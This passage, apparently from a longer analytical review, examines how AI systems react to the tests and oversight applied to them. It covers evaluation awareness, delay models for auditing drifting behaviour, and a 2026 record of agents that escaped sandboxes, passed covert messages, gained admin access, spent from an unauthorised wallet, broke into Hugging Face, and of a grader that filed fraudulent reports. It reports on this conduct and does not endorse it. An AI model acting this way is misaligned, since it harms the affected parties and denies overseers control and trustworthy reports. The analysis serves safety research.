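Even where the full theorem applies, stability may do little for the people affected. The app that averages all past days ends up with forecasts close to one half, which are stable and, in this example, also optimal. Yet every driver still takes the road one day, jamming it, and none takes it the next. Drivers would be better off if the app sent half of them each way, but making the forecasts more accurate would not lead the company to do that. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that in other cases stable solutions have the highest performative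 risk of all.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, go further and reject the search for an equilibrium. They argue that institutions should keep examining what a model does in the world and compare it with what they did before they had the model. Their evidence comes from government work, where the purpose of a prediction is usually to change the outcome. A police department that scores officers for the risk of misconduct wants the high scores to turn out wrong. For such uses their objection is sound, since a model could be stable at any level of misconduct, and the institution would still have to measure whether its effects are good. But a developer who ignores stability may never find out what those effects are, because the data will keep changing with every retraining.

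### When the system under test reacts

In all of these results, people react to a model, and the developer learns from what they do. Safety testing differs because the system testers want to predict may respond to the test. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 consistently find that many models can tell tests from real use to some degree. In the most recent large comparison, *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each closed family did best. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a weaker ability in smaller, open models. Of the 37 they tested, 24 did better than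 chance, but some of these mainly recognised the format of test questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activations differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models studied.

These measurements do not show how often models act on the difference. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which tests whether they can tell the difference but not whether it affects their behaviour when nobody asks. Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to detect tests was only weakly linked to most of the changes in behaviour they measured. However, there is some evidence of an effect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that models take fewer covert actions in some tests when they reason explicitly about being tested, and that removing this reasoning can increase such actions.

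A simple calculation shows why both parts matter. Suppose a system fails at a rate l when its input looks like a test and at a rate h when it doesn't. A share r of the tests look like tests to the system, and so does a share s of real requests. The failure rate in real use then exceeds the measured one by

(r − s) × (h − l)

If a system fails 1 per cent of the time when it judges that it is being tested and 6 per cent of the time when it judges that it is in real use, its measured failure rate depends on how well it tells the two apart. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real uses for tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 2 per cent, while customers will experience 5 per cent. A detector with an AUROC of 0.88 could achieve these detection rates if its scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width. The gap disappears if the system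 can't tell tests from use, or if it behaves the same way in both. Studies of detection measure only how well a system tells tests from use, not how much its behaviour changes as a result.

A model can also behave more safely in real use than in tests. In experiments by Nayan and colleagues, 35 models complied with an average of 18 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt had no added framing. They complied with 13 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and with 12 per cent when it described the situation as real. Emphasising reality made the models at least as cautious as emphasising the test did, so the results don't fully support the researchers' description of test results as an optimistic upper limit on how safely a model will behave. Testers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every system is somewhat less safe than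 it looks.

Evaluation awareness undermines the theorems mainly because they assume that each new observation comes from the distribution that the model in use produces, whereas testers observe the distribution that tests produce. In the example, a forecaster with sublinear regret on test data would settle on a failure rate of 2 per cent. That forecast would be calibrated and stable on every further test, but it would differ from the failure rate among customers by 3 percentage points.

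The original convergence theorem makes two further assumptions that may fail. One is that the reaction doesn't change over time, so using the same model in March and in June produces the same data. In testing, the chosen test takes the place of the model, and the system under test supplies the reaction. If the system keeps notes on earlier tests, or its developer trains it on records of them, it may react differently to the same test later. Farina and Perdomo's version for history-dependent reactions drops this assumption but still requires data from actual use.

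The other assumption is that small changes produce small reactions. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased a set of questions, 13 of 36 models became significantly worse at distinguishing tests from real use, and the direction of the effect varied between models. If behaviour depends on such cues, a slightly reworded test may give a very different result, and no useful value of ε would bound the difference.

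Training on test results can widen the gap between the measured failure rate and the rate in real use. Suppose the developer penalises failures in tests, and this lowers l from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent but leaves h at 6 per cent. The measured rate falls by more than a third, from 2 per cent to 1.28 per cent, while the rate in real use falls by less than 4 per cent, from 5 per cent to 4.82 per cent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because training lowers the measured rate whether or not it lowers the real one.

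The most direct remedy is to measure behaviour in real use, which supplies the data the theorems require. An operator can have staff review a random sample of the assistant's answers to customers, if customers' privacy allows it, although rare failures will seldom appear in the sample. Testers can also make r smaller by building tests from real conversations. In 2025, Williams and colleagues proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. This method suits an assistant that only answers questions, but it is harder to apply to an agent that acts on files, accounts or websites, because a replay has to imitate their responses and any flaw in the imitation can reveal that it is a test.

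## Can correction keep pace with change?

Staff need time to sample a system's answers in real use, judge them, decide on a fix and install it, and the system may keep changing in the meantime. A correction that suited the system in March may be too weak or too strong by the time it takes effect in May.

### Corrections based on old readings

Suppose an auditor wants to hold an assistant's harmful answers at an agreed level. Let x be the number of harmful answers per 1,000 above that level. Updates, stored memories and new uses add c to it every week. Each week the auditor orders a correction that removes k times the latest reading, but that reading is τ weeks old. (The letters have new meanings again.) The excess in week n + 1 is then

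x(n + 1) = x(n) + c − k · x(n − τ)

If the error x settles, each correction must remove exactly what the drift adds. Then kx = c, so the lasting error is c/k. A stronger correction leaves a smaller error, provided that x still settles.

If c = 1 and k = 0.8, x settles at 1.25 when there is no delay. If the readings are two weeks old, x climbs to 3.2 in week 4, because the first corrections rely on readings from before the trouble began. The auditor then keeps correcting an error that has already shrunk, and x falls to −1.4 in week 8. The assistant is now stricter than agreed and may be refusing reasonable requests. By week 13, x has risen to 5.2, and the swings keep growing.

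At the largest workable k, the swings neither grow nor die out. Let e be the distance of x from c/k, so that e(n + 1) − e(n) = −k · e(n − τ), and suppose that e follows a steady wave, cos(ωn). Over one week the wave changes by

cos(ω(n + 1)) − cos(ωn) = −2 sin(ω/2) · cos(ω(n + ½) − π/2)

This has to equal −k · cos(ω(n − τ)). The two cosines match if ω = π/(2τ + 1), and then k = 2 sin(ω/2). Correction is therefore stable only if

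0 < k < 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)) = 2 cos(τπ/(2τ + 1))

| Delay τ in weeks | k must be below | Lasting error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5c |
| 1 | 1 | c |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.6c |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.9c |
| 12 | 0.13 | 8.0c |

A careful auditor would stay well below these limits, because swings near the limit die out slowly and real delays vary. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) proves stability under a stricter limit, τ^τ/(τ + 1)^(τ + 1), which also covers delays that vary up to τ and corrections that vary in strength. For a delay of two weeks, it allows a k of 0.15, which leaves a lasting error of 6.75c. The auditor could instead cancel the whole reading at once and wait until the effect shows up in the data. With the same delay, x would vary between 3c and 5c.

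Delay matters even more when errors compound, for example because agents copy one another's tricks. If x also grows by a share g of itself each week, k must be larger than g to shrink x, while the delay still sets an upper limit on k. The two limits meet at g = 1/τ, so with readings that are four weeks old, no value of k can contain an error that grows by 25 per cent a week.

In a real audit regime, x would be a measured failure rate, and c would be whatever retraining, memory and changing use add to it between audits. The delay τ would run from the behaviour until a fix takes effect, so it would include the time taken to measure, investigate and decide. The analogy is loose because real drift is rarely steady and nobody knows in advance how much of an error a given fix will remove. Adaptive control could estimate both the drift and the effect of a fix, but only from the same delayed measurements.

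Like any feedback, correction also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. For learning systems, this includes any lasting damage an agent can do before the correction takes effect, such as leaking a hospital's records.

### Changes below the layer that people watch

Faster audits help only if they measure what drives the behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that people who oversee self-changing agents tend to watch the parts that are easiest to read, while the agent's behaviour depends on others. The paper divides an agent into five layers and gives each an illustrative "governance load":

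load = (speed of change × effect on behaviour × difficulty of reversal) / (visibility + 0.05)

| Layer | What it contains | How visible changes are | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Abilities from the original training | Only through behaviour | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Habits such as refusing harmful requests | Only through behaviour | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | Files that describe the agent's role and character | High | 0.02 |
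| Memory | Notes from past tasks | Medium | 0.61 |
| Weight changes | Updates to the parameters while the agent is in use | Very low | 0.90 |

An agent may rewrite its self-narrative more often than anything else, but when the narrative is stored in a text file, a person can compare two versions and restore the old one. Even after reading an agent's stored notes, though, a person may not be able to tell how strongly they will affect its next decision.

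Tallam chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and the ranking depends on them. For memory, Tallam assumes a reversibility of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the operator saved a copy every night and could restore it at will, 0.9 might be fairer, and the load would fall from 0.61 to 0.09. Tallam also recommends reviewing an agent at the pace of its deepest changing layer. If an agent updates its parameters once a month and its memory every hour, an operator following that rule could review it only monthly and miss hundreds of changes to the memory. It seems safer to review each layer at its own pace.

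Tallam tested the main claim in an experiment that the paper calls preliminary. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini began with a self-description that told it to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memories in place. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, for how decisive they were. The original agent scored 2.0, the edited agent with its memories 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4. So

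(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

of the change survived. An auditor who checked only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

This result is plausible, since the agent could still read notes showing that users wanted speed. A second test, with two small models from different companies, is harder to interpret. Tallam replaced the agent's memories with 50 generic technical questions and answers, and measured how far the agent's answers moved from its original ones in wording and meaning. Most of the change again seemed to remain after restoration. But for one of the models, the restored agent's answers were about as far from the originals in meaning (0.149) as those of an agent with the edited description and no memories (0.153). Tallam acknowledges that adding any text to a model's input might have this effect. The test also compared the original answers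 only with themselves, so it doesn't show how much two answers from an unchanged agent would differ by chance.

### Response times in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a detailed chronology in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes cases that the company found later, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) covers a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. The table combines the dates from these three sources.

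| What the agents did | Date | When OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began leaving messages for one another on an internal server | 12 May | About 26 May | Server offline on 5 July |
| Gained administrator access to that server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June | Server offline on 5 July |
| Paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet they had no permission to use | 26 June | September | Disclosed in October |
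| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Evaluation stopped and containment begun by 20 July |
| Escaped during a training run | 20 September | By 25 September | Training paused until 1 October |

Slow sensors explain only part of these delays. The alert of 27 June came within a day after the agents gained administrator access. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Eight days later, after the server had failed, OpenAI took it offline. In the model's terms, the reading was about a day old, and most of the delay came from the decision.

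That correction didn't last either. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the route the agents had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. In the delay model, drift doesn't depend on the correction, but these agents kept looking for a way around it.

The July events also fit Tallam's argument about layers. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had been trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Rebuilding the server removed the board but not anything the model had learned from using it. The order of events does not prove that this training caused the later behaviour, but checking only the rebuilt server could not have ruled that out.

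Other incidents took longer to find. According to Forlini, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The latest was from 6 October, so it was public within ten days. Detection may have become faster, but this incident doesn't show that it has, because an October incident could be on the list by mid-October only if it was found quickly.

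Outsiders see even less. Infobae reports that California alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and disclosed only 27 of those cases. No court has tested these figures yet, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety, according to Inc. Russia. The two sides may partly disagree about what to count. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident.

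The same record contains evidence that developers can act quickly, even when doing so sets back their own work. OpenAI began containing the July incident within about a day of the 19 July alert, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says some other research continued under restrictions. In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, a decision thezvi discussed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

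Stopping a model is the strongest correction available, and it works even if nobody knows what went wrong. Shelving a release also protects customers, but it does nothing about harm during training and testing, which is when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

California says the September pause lasted five days, but OpenAI said in a statement carried by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* that training resumed 11 days after the pause began. They may be counting from different dates, since the escape was on 20 September and OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. Neither figure shows whether the pause was long enough, which depends on whether the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training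 after security overhaul* (2026).

### Slower updates, faster measurement and reversible changes

Slowing updates reduces c, and halving the weekly drift halves the lasting error. But a developer who saves up four weekly updates and releases them together may cause just as much drift over the month. The delay therefore helps only if less changes overall or if someone tests the system between updates. Slower retraining also doesn't slow the changes that occur when an agent adds to its own memory after every job.

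Slowing down delays research and useful updates, including updates that repair dangerous flaws. OpenAI reports that its stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that slows down alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

Faster measurement reduces τ, which permits stronger correction. Under the system OpenAI described in August, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the evaluation kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule may matter as much as the faster sensors because it also shortens the time taken to decide. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the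 break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it covers. False alarms also interrupt legitimate work. Where people do the measuring, more frequent reports are less accurate unless the auditor hires more staff. If staff review 10,000 answers a month and 2 per cent are harmful, the measured rate is typically off by about 0.14 percentage points by chance. If they report daily on a thirtieth of those answers, it is typically off by about 0.77 points.

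Automated monitors avoid that shortage of staff, but they can fail in other ways. Forlini recounts that in the 6 October incident, a model OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. One of the flaws that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Outside researchers may find more such problems. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has begun a pilot that gives four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material, so the pilot may not shorten the delay for problems that nobody anticipated.

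Making changes reversible does not change c or τ, but it lets the operator fully correct a problem as soon as someone finds it. The operator keeps dated copies of the parameters, instructions, memory and tools, and restores them all together. In Tallam's experiment, restoring the careful description and clearing the memories would have given the model exactly its original input. Regulators that approve a range of changes in advance could make such copies a condition of approval.

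Changes to a learning system become harder to reverse the longer the delay. The agents' first message appeared on 12 May, and OpenAI began containing the Hugging Face incident 69 days later. An operator who discovered a corrupted memory after 69 days would have to discard everything useful the assistant had learned in that time, or pay people to sort the good notes from the bad. Reversal also requires finding every copy. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but six days later it had to shut down a version it had missed.

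Restoring an old copy also doesn't undo the effects a system has already had on other people. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and keys, but its security team spent two weeks repairing the damage, according to California's complaint. If an agent can do lasting damage in ten minutes, an alert after 30 minutes is too late, and only a restriction already in place can prevent the damage.
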